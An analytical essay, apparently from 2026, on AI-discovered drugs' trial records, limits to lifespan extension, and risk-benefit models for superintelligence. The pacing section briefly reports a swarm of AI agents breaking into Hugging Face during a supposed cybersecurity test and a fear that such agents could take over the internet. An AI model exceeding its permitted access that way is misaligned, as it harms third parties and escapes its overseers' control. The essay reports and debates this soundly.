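*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first careful count. Madura Jayatunga works at the Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies. By the end of 2023, 24 molecules from companies built around AI had completed Phase I, and 21 (88%) had succeeded, compared with the paper's estimate of 40% to 65% as the industry's usual rate. In Phase II, only four of ten had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

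*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, suggests a natural explanation: AI has become good at making safe, well-behaved molecules but not yet at predicting whether acting on a target will help patients.

Jayatunga's team projected that if these rates held, and Phase III went as it usually does, the chance of getting from Phase I to the market would rise from 5–10% to about 9–18%. The trade group's success rates allow a similar calculation:

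| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Chance of approval from Phase I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 8% |
| AI helps in Phase I only | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Both rates from the count | 88% | 40% | 18% |

Based on Paul and colleagues' cost figures, even the middle row would cut spending per approved drug by about a fifth, because companies would need fewer candidates. It is also slightly above the 12% that Narasimhan hopes for. The last row would give 2.3 times as many approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials, which is less than half of what the slowest version of Amodei's compressed century requires.

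There are reasons to doubt the Phase I figure of 21 successes out of 24. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* relays an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes use well-understood targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A start-up with one or two drugs is also reluctant to abandon them, whereas a large company may drop a safe drug to pursue a more promising project. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements rather than independent registries. Chance is a less likely explanation for the high success rate, because the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 68% to 97%, above the industry average of 52%.

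The Phase II figure is much less certain. Four successes in ten is compatible with any true rate between about 12% and 74%, so it doesn't rule out a large improvement, though it makes one slightly less likely. Exactly four successes in ten would be about 1.5 times as likely if AI had made no difference to the usual 29% success rate as if AI had doubled it.

More recent counts have added little. Haque and Sai-Palm, who declared no financial ties to companies, presented one, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. They found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies in human trials, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed Phase I, but only eight had completed Phase II.

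Eight is fewer than the ten that Jayatunga's team counted more than two years earlier. The number of drugs that have completed a trial can't fall over time, so the two teams must have used different definitions. Other trackers list about 175 drugs in human trials, rather than 117. Anyone quoting a success rate for AI-designed drugs should therefore say whose list it comes from.

IQVIA (2026), which sells data and trial services to the drug industry, counted only programmes whose use of AI it had verified. These programmes had about the same Phase II success rate as similar drugs made without AI, and too few had finished Phase III to analyse. IQVIA saw signs of improvement among small companies, but not in the industry as a whole.

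BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investments, thinks early trial results justify the high valuations of AI drug companies. That is a reasonable reading of the Phase I results, but a company's value depends mostly on Phase II and III, where nobody has yet shown an improvement.

### Why the failures failed

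Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, was founded on REC-994, a drug meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation. In this disease, clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. Researchers at the University of Utah switched off a gene linked to the disease in human cells and used software to recognise how the cells' appearance changed. They then screened about 2,100 known compounds for any that made the cells look healthy again. One of the best, which became REC-994, also cut the lesion burden in mice by about half.

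Recursion gave 62 patients either the drug REC-994 or a placebo for a year. In September 2024 it reported that the drug was safe and that scans showed signs of smaller lesions in patients on the higher dose. But neither the patients nor their doctors saw an improvement. Longer follow-up didn't confirm that the lesions were smaller, and in May 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994 along with two other drugs.

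The software had found a compound that made sick cells look healthy, as its makers intended. But a cell's appearance in a dish was a poor guide to how patients would feel, just as plaques in mice had been a poor guide for Alzheimer's. Reading the images more accurately wouldn't have fixed this.

In April 2023, BenevolentAI announced that an eczema cream whose target its software had helped choose had failed to relieve itching or inflammation in Phase II. The company soon cut up to 180 jobs. Verge Genomics used AI to search data from human tissue for a way to treat ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the resulting drug never got beyond an early trial.

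In other cases, people picked the target and AI mostly designed the molecule. One was DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that IntuitionLabs calls the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Exscientia, a British company, and its Japanese partner, now called Sumitomo Pharma, finished the exploratory research in less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years. Sumitomo abandoned the drug two years later because it had not met the trial's criteria. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* says its safety had looked good, so some people might count it as a Phase I success and others as a failure.

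Exscientia also stopped a cancer drug after a competitor's results suggested that drugs of its type did not work well, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of failures in the field. Schrödinger ended work on a leukaemia drug in August 2025 after two patients in a Phase I trial died from causes related to the treatment. Schrödinger's methods had also helped to make zasocitinib, so the same technique can produce a good drug for one disease and a dangerous one for another.

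Of these six failures, only the leukaemia drug clearly failed because it was harmful. In four of the others, the main problem seems to have been the biology, which AI had helped choose in three cases. Six famous cases are a biased sample, but they support Koller's view that finding the right target is harder than making the molecule.

### Rentosertib, the best test so far

Rentosertib is the most interesting drug in this group because AI supplied both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs and kills about half of patients within five years of diagnosis. Software from Insilico Medicine analysed biological data and identified a protein called TNIK as the target. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Other programs then designed molecules to block it. Insilico says the whole search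 took less than 18 months.

Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the Phase IIa results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The 12-week trial had 71 patients at Chinese hospitals (21 of them, according to *Redefining drug discovery*). One group took a placebo, and three others took 30 milligrams of the drug once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day, with 17 or 18 patients in each of the four groups. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo, although liver problems and diarrhoea made some patients stop taking the drug.

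The team also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The paper's placebo figure is the one to use, though some articles give a loss of 62.3 millilitres, which comes from Insilico's first announcement in 2024 and makes the drug look better.

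An actual rise would be remarkable, because the older drugs for this disease only slow the loss. But the groups were tiny. The 95% range for the average change was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres on the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 on the placebo. A rough calculation from those ranges puts the difference between the two groups at about 119 millilitres, with a 95% range from about −10 to 250. So the drug probably helped, but chance could still explain the result. The trial also compared three doses with the placebo, which made it more likely that at least one would look impressive by chance.

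Promising early results in this disease have failed to hold up before. In 2018 the Belgian company Galapagos published a 12-week trial of another drug, ziritaxestat, in 23 patients. Lung capacity rose slightly in patients on the drug and fell in those on the placebo, much as with rentosertib. Galapagos then ran two larger trials with about 1,300 patients in total, and stopped both in 2021 because the drug wasn't helping.

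Rentosertib has also reached Phase III, with the first patient dosed in September 2026. Insilico plans to enrol about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for a year with the drug or a placebo. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

If the trial succeeds and approval takes about another year, rentosertib will reach patients in late 2030. Insilico settled on the molecule in early 2021, so the search must have begun around the middle of 2019. The whole project would then take about 11 years, two or three years less than Paul and colleagues' average of 13.5. That difference is roughly the time AI saved on the first step.

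### A cancer vaccine made for each patient

Moderna and Merck's experimental cancer vaccine uses AI to tailor the product to each patient. After surgeons remove a tumour, the companies compare its DNA with that of the patient's healthy cells to find mutations. An algorithm ranks the mutations by how likely the immune system is to recognise the abnormal proteins they produce, and selects up to 34. Moderna then makes an mRNA vaccine that trains the patient's immune cells to attack cells carrying those mutations.

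After surgery, all 157 melanoma patients in a Phase II trial got Keytruda, Merck's immune-boosting cancer drug, and about two thirds also got the vaccine. After roughly two years, 22% of the vaccine group and 40% of the others had died or had their cancer return. After five years, the vaccine group's risk of recurrence or death was still about half that of the others.

AI is necessary to this vaccine in a way it wasn't to zasocitinib, because nobody could rank thousands of mutations by hand for every patient. But the trial couldn't show how much AI helped. That would require comparing the vaccine with one whose mutations were chosen by a simpler rule. The Phase III trial, which reported in August 2026, also compared Keytruda with and without the vaccine, so it has the same limitation. Decades of work on mRNA and the immune system also contributed to the result.

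The vaccine is evidence for a more limited version of the optimists' case. It suggests that AI can make some treatments possible, as well as speed up the design of ordinary drugs. But it is not a cure for cancer in general. Melanoma has many mutations to target and responds unusually well to immune treatments, and the patients in these trials had already had their tumours removed.

### Trials are testing old AI

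All these drugs come from AI that now looks primitive. The Utah researchers published their screen in 2015, Exscientia designed DSP-1181 before 2020, and Insilico settled on rentosertib a few months before the full AlphaFold paper came out. None came from agents like those that designed the protein binders in 2026. Haque and Sai-Palm found that the typical company took six and a half years to get from its founding to its first human trial, so even new companies bring fairly old technology to patients.

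The delay will continue for drugs designed with newer AI. If a chemist finished a molecule in December 2026 using the best AI available, then at Paul and colleagues' average pace, the first good evidence on whether the drug works would arrive at the end of 2031, less than five years before the deadline in Amodei's video.

Hassabis had expected his company, Isomorphic Labs, to start its first clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. By the middle of the year, the company had not named a drug it would test in people or given one to a patient, according to IntuitionLabs. A year's delay is common in this industry and is weak evidence about whether the drugs will work. But it suggests adding time to any date Hassabis gives, because even the start of Phase I slipped, and that is much easier to predict than curing a disease.

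Optimists can fairly say that today's trial results underestimate today's AI, since the drugs were designed with older systems. How much depends on why the drugs failed. Better design software would quickly fix badly made drugs, but most of the failures above involved a misleading target or laboratory model. The AI of 2019 could mainly look for patterns in existing data. A system that can plan new experiments might choose targets much better, but no human trial has tested that yet.

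These results are therefore strong evidence against claims that AI drug companies have already solved drug development, but only weak evidence for or against Amodei's predictions about what powerful AI would do.

### Results that could change the discount

The next few years will bring several announcements, and the most publicised will probably be among the least informative.

| Expected date | Result | Who chose the target |
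|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | FDA decision on zasocitinib | people |
| Late 2028 to early 2029 | Phase III of GB-0895, for severe asthma | people |
| October 2029 | Phase III of rentosertib | AI |

Approval of zasocitinib should hardly change anyone's estimate, because its Phase III results are already public and regulators approve about 91% of the drugs companies submit. A refusal would be more surprising, but the reason would probably be side effects or paperwork.

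GB-0895 is an antibody that the American company Generate Biomedicines improved with AI so that patients need an injection only every six months. An older antibody, Tezspire, already treats asthma by blocking the same protein but requires an injection every four weeks. If GB-0895 succeeds, it would again show that AI can improve on a known idea.

Rentosertib's result will be more informative, but it will come from a single trial. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug like this has a 70% chance of passing Phase III if AI is good at choosing targets and a 40% chance if it isn't. Success would multiply the odds that AI is good at choosing targets by 1.75 (0.7 ÷ 0.4), and failure would halve them (0.3 ÷ 0.6). Someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance that AI is good at this would raise it to 43% after a success or lower it to 18% after a failure.

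The total number of Phase II successes will eventually be better evidence than any one drug's result. By the standard formula for comparing success rates, researchers need results from about 20 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 29% to 58%, and from about 140 drugs if the rise is only to 40%.

By Haque and Sai-Palm's figures, up to 52 drugs have finished Phase I but not Phase II. Even if companies drop half of them, 26 should produce results by about 2029, enough to detect a doubling of the success rate if AI has caused one. A smaller improvement might not be detectable until well into the 2030s, and by then drugs designed with the AI of 2026 will have results too.

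## Whether lifespans could double

Even a much higher success rate for new drugs would leave Amodei's boldest promise, a doubling of the human lifespan, a long way off. *Machines of Loving Grace* includes it in his compressed century. Amodei pointed out that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to 75, so he thought it was "on trend" for another century of progress to double it again, to 150. In January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that with AI "we may be able to get that in five to ten years". Gizmodo's headline, *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade*, replaced his "may" with "will".

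Amodei concedes that slowing ageing is a different problem from curing diseases. He still thinks scientists would probably find a way to continue the trend in lifespans, because smooth trends in complicated things always come from a mix of very different causes.

But another 35-year gain, like the one from 40 to 75, would bring life expectancy to 110, not 150. Amodei gets to 150 only by assuming that a century of progress multiplies life expectancy instead of adding to it. For most of the 20th century, people in rich countries gained about three years per decade, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. At that rate, another century would add about 30 years.

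### Where the extra years came from

"Lifespan" can mean several things. Life expectancy at birth is how long a baby would live, on average, if one year's death rates for people of every age never changed. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone has reached, which is 122, by Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997. Healthy lifespan, or health span, is the number of years a person spends in good health.

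Life expectancy can rise a lot without old people living any longer. Suppose one baby in five dies at birth and everyone else dies at 70. Life expectancy is then 0.8 × 70 = 56 years. If doctors save all the babies, everyone lives to 70 and life expectancy rises by 14 years, but doctors can't repeat that gain.

Much of the 20th century's gain was of this kind. Cutler and Meara (2001), in *Changes in the Age Distribution of Mortality Over the 20th Century*, worked out how many years of American life expectancy came from lower death rates in each age group:

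| Age group | 1900–1940 | 1940–1960 | 1960–1990 | Total years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| 1 to 14 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| 15 to 44 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| 45 to 64 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 65 and over | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Combined effects | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| All ages | 15.9 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 27.4 |

(The combined effects arise because saving a baby adds more years if old people are living longer too.)

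Lower death rates before age 15 account for 12.7 of the 27.4 years gained in life expectancy, while lower death rates after 65 account for only 3.4. Around the time of the First World War, about one American baby in ten died before its first birthday. By 2002 the figure was 7 in 1,000, according to the American population research group PRB (2002). Saving all seven would have added only about half a year to life expectancy.

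Medical research also had little to do with the fastest gains. The decline of infectious diseases accounts for about three quarters of the fall in American death rates between 1900 and 1940, and deaths from pneumonia and tuberculosis had already fallen substantially when doctors first got drugs to treat them. Researchers mostly credit better food and public health measures. Powerful AI might be a brilliant biologist, but biologists didn't produce most of the early gains in the trend Amodei wants it to continue.

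The trend has since slowed. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. If the gains made by people born from 1900 to 1938 had continued, those born in 1980 in the leading country would live to 100 on average. The forecast gains in the leading countries are 37% to 52% smaller, and no birth year is forecast to reach an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, because so few of them now die that reducing their death rate further would add little to life expectancy. The forecasts extrapolate from past death rates, so they don't account for any future treatment for ageing.

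### Why curing diseases adds so few years

Further gains have to come mostly from older people, and curing one disease helps them less than one might expect. A woman cured of cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's risk of stroke, dementia and pneumonia. S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compares this to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which more moles come up, and faster, the longer people live.

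In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz, a British actuary, noticed that an adult's risk of dying grows by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In rich countries today it doubles about every eight years:

risk at age x = risk at age 30 × 2^((x − 30) ÷ 8)

Suppose a treatment halves this risk at every age. A person of 70 then has the risk that a person of 62 used to have. Every adult is in effect eight years younger, so life expectancy rises by roughly eight years. A second halving adds another eight, and in general:

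years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(old risk ÷ new risk)

Log₂ is the number of halvings. Cancer and heart disease each cause about a fifth of American deaths, so the formula gives these rough results:

| Change in the risk of death at every adult age | Years gained |
|---|---|
| Cancer disappears (20% lower) | 2.6 |
| Cancer and heart disease both disappear (40% lower) | 5.9 |
| All risks halve | 8 |
| All risks fall by 95% | 35 |
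| All risks fall 430-fold | 70 |

The first two rows assume each disease causes the same share of deaths at every age, which isn't quite right, but more detailed calculations also give about three years for cancer.

Amodei wrote in his essay that a 95% reduction in cancer deaths seemed possible. If AI achieved the same reduction for every other cause of death, including car crashes, life expectancy would rise from about 80 to about 115. Reaching 150 would require cutting death rates about 430-fold. In Hong Kong, 25.6% of people who turn 100 die within a year, according to *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100*. A 430-fold reduction would lower that to about 1 in 1,700, roughly a young adult's risk of dying within a year.

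Very few people get near such ages now. Italy had 23,548 people aged 100 or over at the start of 2025, but *Why Some People Live Past 100* estimates that only about 20 living Italians are 110 or older. Even if the risk of dying stopped rising at 100 and stayed at the Hong Kong figure, about one centenarian in 2.6 million would reach 150.

### Have the longest-lived countries reached a limit?

Olshansky predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85. In 2024 he and three colleagues published a test of that idea in *Nature Aging*, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived people, plus Hong Kong and the United States.

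Gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, where people live longest, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100. Olshansky's team calculated that if life expectancy had kept rising at its old pace, about 6% of Japanese women would live to 150. He told Scientific American that the team avoided the word "ridiculous" in the paper but hoped readers would see the result that way.

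An older forecast supports the same conclusion. In 2004 the demographer James Vaupel, who had long argued against fixed limits, said in *In Methuselah's Mould* that life expectancy would keep rising by 2.5 years per decade. Japanese women's life expectancy was then 85, so at that rate it would have reached 90 by 2024, but it reached 87. Even Vaupel, one of the optimists, thought only that it might reach 100 in six decades.

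Olshansky's critics mostly accept his data but object to the paper's title, which calls radical life extension in this century implausible. Aubrey de Grey, who runs a foundation for research on reversing ageing, told the website Lifespan.io that the paper gives no basis for calling breakthroughs against ageing implausible (*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*). Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called the paper a compelling account of the recent past. He bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 was already alive, and he says the paper changes nothing about the bet.

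William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, makes the best objection. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), he points out that nobody introduced a treatment intended to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, so data from those years can't show whether one would work. Olshansky's team agrees that its limits "are not brick walls". People have also been too pessimistic before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that in the 1960s many people thought death rates had little further to fall, just before deaths from heart disease began to drop.

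Olshansky's results are therefore good evidence against Amodei's extrapolation, but hardly any evidence about a drug that slows ageing. Amodei's prediction depends on such a drug, because the old trend won't raise lifespans to 150 years.

The same study suggests that the eight-year rule may overstate gains in life expectancy. The rule implies that death rates must fall by about 8% to add one year. Olshansky's team calculated a similar figure, 9.5%, to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, but 20.3% to raise women's from 88 to 89.

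### Slowing ageing instead

Doubling lifespans looks much more achievable if a treatment slows the rise in the risk of death with age. If the risk doubled every 16 years from age 30 onwards, instead of every eight, life expectancy would go from about 80 to about 115 under Gompertz's formula, the same as with a 95% cut in every cause of death. For life expectancy to reach 150, the risk would have to double only about every 26 years, which means ageing at a little under a third of the normal speed. That sounds very hard, though not absurd like the 430-fold cut in every cause of death that would give the same result. Slowing ageing that much may be harder than it sounds if ageing turns out to be dozens of separate processes.

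Much smaller successes would be worth having. Slowing ageing by a tenth from age 30 would add about four years of life, more than curing cancer would. It should also delay many diseases at once, so a good part of the extra time would be healthy. Olshansky wants researchers to aim for longer health spans rather than longer lives, and Mair wants them to aim for both.

People who are already old would gain less from slower ageing. Someone who began the half-speed treatment at 60 would gain roughly 11 years. To reach 150, that person would need a treatment that reversed existing damage, and probably a series of successively better ones. This is the idea behind "escape velocity", the point at which treatments improve faster than people age. Amodei suggests that people might reach it once lifespans are 150, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. De Grey (2004) argued against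 more cautious colleagues in an essay titled *Escape Velocity*. He wrote that several prominent researchers thought medicine could lengthen life by perhaps 30%, from 80 years to 104.

### From mice to people

Nearly all the evidence that drugs can slow ageing comes from animals. Mair describes the best-known way to slow ageing in animals, which is to feed them less. Worms, flies and mice that eat 20% or 30% fewer calories live longer and get cancer and heart disease later. This is probably because an animal short of food does better to maintain its body and breed after the famine than to breed at once.

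In 2025, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that mice lived about 30% longer on a combination of rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, and trametinib, a cancer drug. Amodei cites drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. If people also lived 30% longer, life expectancy would rise by 24 years, about a third of the increase needed for the doubling Amodei describes.

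Human lifespans probably would not double. Changing a single gene can double the life of a laboratory worm, but the largest gains in mice are much smaller. Two long experiments on monkeys produced conflicting results on whether underfeeding extended their lives. Long-lived species such as humans may already have evolved much of the protection that these treatments give mice.

Amodei also mentions turtles that live 200 years. Bowhead whales are a better example, since they show that a large mammal can live about that long. But their bodies evolved over millions of years, and a drug would have to change a human body that is already grown.

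Human results so far are modest. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, people took rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. Women on the higher dose gained some muscle, but the drug did not change the amount of fat around the internal organs, the trial's main measure. Mair has more hope for what he calls moonshots, such as making old cells young again by turning them partway back into stem cells. In January 2026 American regulators allowed the company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of this approach, in patients with damaged optic nerves. Success would be remarkable, but it would show that the method can repair an eye, not that it can lengthen life.

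### How anyone would know

A drug that immediately halved the risk of death would be easy to test. By the usual formula for survival trials, about 65 deaths would be enough to detect the effect. In rich countries, 70-year-olds have roughly a 2% chance of dying each year, so a trial with 2,000 of them would reach that number in a little over two years.

A drug that halved the speed of ageing would take much longer to prove, because the treated and untreated groups would start with the same risk and separate slowly. After five years, the treated group's yearly risk would be only 20% lower. A five-year trial would need about 21,000 people to detect this, and a ten-year trial about 2,200. Even then, researchers would know only that the drug had slowed ageing between 70 and 80, not whether it kept working at 110 or whether something that rarely kills people today would kill most of them at 120.

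An accepted marker of ageing would save much of this time, as surrogate endpoints do in ordinary trials. Amodei guesses that it may be the most important thing researchers need. He wants it to be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Some heart drugs, for example, steadied patients' heartbeats but raised their death rate.

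The leading candidates are ageing clocks, programs that estimate a person's biological age, often from chemical marks on DNA. Mair thinks researchers can already use such measurements to tell whether someone is ageing unusually fast. But different clocks can give different results. In a two-year American trial, one clock showed that volunteers who cut their calories by about 12% aged 2% to 3% more slowly, but two others showed no slowing. AI could probably build a better clock from stored blood samples of people who have since died. But as with an early test for Alzheimer's, researchers could validate it only with a treatment that works, and they would have to wait for the patients to live out their longer lives.

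How soon the promise could be kept therefore depends heavily on what counts as keeping it. Doubling becomes possible once someone develops a treatment that would let people live to 150. If nearly everyone then took it and death rates collapsed at all ages, official life expectancy could reach 150 within a year or two, because statisticians calculate it from current death rates, but nobody would yet have lived that long. No living person with a verified age has reached 120, so nobody can turn 150 before the end of 2056, and a patient who is 60 in 2036 would have to wait until 2126.

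Amodei acknowledges part of this in a footnote, writing that we might double the lifespan within his 5 to 10 years and not know it yet. That is fair, but the deadline could then pass without anyone knowing whether he was right. The discount on an actual 150-year-old by the mid-2030s is 100%, however good AI becomes. The discount on a treatment that could eventually let someone live that long should still be much larger than on a cure for any single cancer. Researchers would have to slow human ageing about threefold when nobody has yet shown that a drug can slow it at all, and they would have time for perhaps one ten-year trial.

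## What the discount does to judgments of risk and benefit

Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, set out the argument that if AI will soon cure cancer, anyone who slows AI down is letting people die. He called this the "invisible graveyard" in his Center for Humane Technology interview with Javorsky. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and Harris, who lost his mother to it, has seen the hope of a cure outweigh every reason for caution, even among people working on AI policy.

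The strength of the argument against delaying AI depends on the discount. Delay does great harm if a cure is 90% likely and five years away, and much less if it is 5% likely and thirty years away.

### The debate over pacing

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* repeated his promise about major diseases but also asked AI companies to slow down. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while supposedly taking a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

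Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company almost like employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach a deal with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares.

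On 30 November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

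Amodei and Lifland both want AI to slow down, but Amodei is talking about a year or two and Lifland about much longer. To choose between them, it helps to know how many cures we would lose with a year's delay.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make human extinction an academic subject, has made the most detailed attempt to weigh the cures against the danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He considers only the interests of people now alive (a "person-affecting view") and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside exotic questions such as whether we live in a simulation.

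Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient at once. Without it, the risk on any one day is small, but it adds up, and the patient will probably die within months. If the operation succeeds, the patient gains years of better health. Some critics of AI companies compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

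His simplest model has only three numbers. L0 is the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, L1 is the number they would have left if it succeeds, and the risk is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk) × L1 > L0, or equivalently risk < 1 − L0/L1

The right-hand side of the second version is the break-even risk. Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L1 he assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

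By Bostrom's calculation, AI with a 96% chance of killing everyone would still raise the average life expectancy of people now alive. He doesn't say that people should accept such a risk, and most of his paper is about more complicated models that support more caution.

### How much the size of the promise matters

The 97% break-even risk depends on a promise nearly ten times as large as Amodei's 150-year lifespan, and even Amodei's promise deserves a very large discount. Bostrom also considers a success that leaves ageing unsolved and adds only 20 years, which lowers the break-even risk to 33%. His formula works for gains of any size. The table adds two more cases and shows what happens if success is uncertain and people otherwise gain nothing. The uncertainty here is only about translation.

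| Years left if the promise is kept | Break-even risk if the promise is certain | If it has a 10% chance | If it has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (nobody ages) | 97% | 77% | 25% |
| 115 (a 35-year-old lives to 150) | 65% | 16% | 2% |
| 60 (20 extra years) | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 45 (5 extra years) | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

The gain in the last row is a little less than people would get if cancer and heart disease both disappeared. On this measure, even a guaranteed cure for these two leading causes of death would justify a risk of only about one in nine.

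A 90% discount on the probability lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 77% in the first row, but from 65% to 16% in the second. In the first row, even a 10% chance of 1,400 years is worth 136 extra years on average, more than three times what people have left now. Someone who is 99% sure the idea is wrong would still expect to gain 13.6 years on average, more than a guaranteed cure for cancer and heart disease would add.

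That is a good reason to distrust the first row. The break-even risk would be 77%, 25% or 3% depending on whether the chance of abolishing ageing is 10%, 1% or 0.1%, and nobody can tell which it is. Evidence about drug trials can help people choose between the lower rows, but it can't establish the chance of abolishing ageing.

Discounting the date changes the break-even risk much less. Suppose superintelligence arrived today but people had to wait 20 years for the treatment that stops ageing, dying at the usual rate in the meantime. In Bostrom's simple model, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 95%, because those who survived the wait would gain so much that the average gain would hardly change.

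Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Most people value the next ten years more than ten years far in the future, so he also calculates the risks with each extra year counting for somewhat less than the one before. A curve from health economics lowers the break-even risks in the first row from 97%, 77% and 25% to roughly 93%, 56% and 11%.

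People may also care less about later years. If each year counts 3% less than the year before, Bostrom's middle assumption, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44% for 1,400 years and from 65% to 30% for 115 years. Centuries of extra life then add little, because most of them are too far away to matter much.

The prospect of better lives, however, raises the acceptable risk. Bostrom lets people multiply the years by their quality, so 45 years that are twice as good count as 90, and the break-even risk rises from 11% to 56%. Superintelligence might make people much richer without curing any disease, so someone who heavily discounts the medical promise could still accept a large risk, but would need to argue for it on nonmedical grounds.

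### Why cures count for more than money

In a 2024 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied the trade-off between wealth and the risk of extinction. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can choose when to stop using it.

Jones found that how long society should use the AI depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If every doubling of income is worth the same to them, society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster than that, as many economists think it does, society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

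He then assumed that AI would also reduce ordinary deaths. By Bostrom's summary, this greatly increases the total risk that society should accept. A rich person gains little from more money but still very much wants not to die. Lives saved can also be compared directly with the lives that AI might end.

In a model like Jones's, economic growth alone may justify only a few years of danger, and the promised medical benefits have to justify the rest. This helps to explain why the heads of AI companies talk about cancer so much. If we expect only a tenth of those benefits, the acceptable risk should fall most of the way back to what growth alone would justify.

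### Now, later or never

The break-even risk compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Hardly anyone in the pacing debate wants to give it up forever, so the relevant comparison is usually between launching now and launching later. A patient who would rather have a risky operation than none may still do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the people now alive. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would result in 62 million more deaths. But each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 82 million deaths, so the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk by more than three quarters of a point. Amodei expects a year or two of safety work to lower the risk by far more than that.

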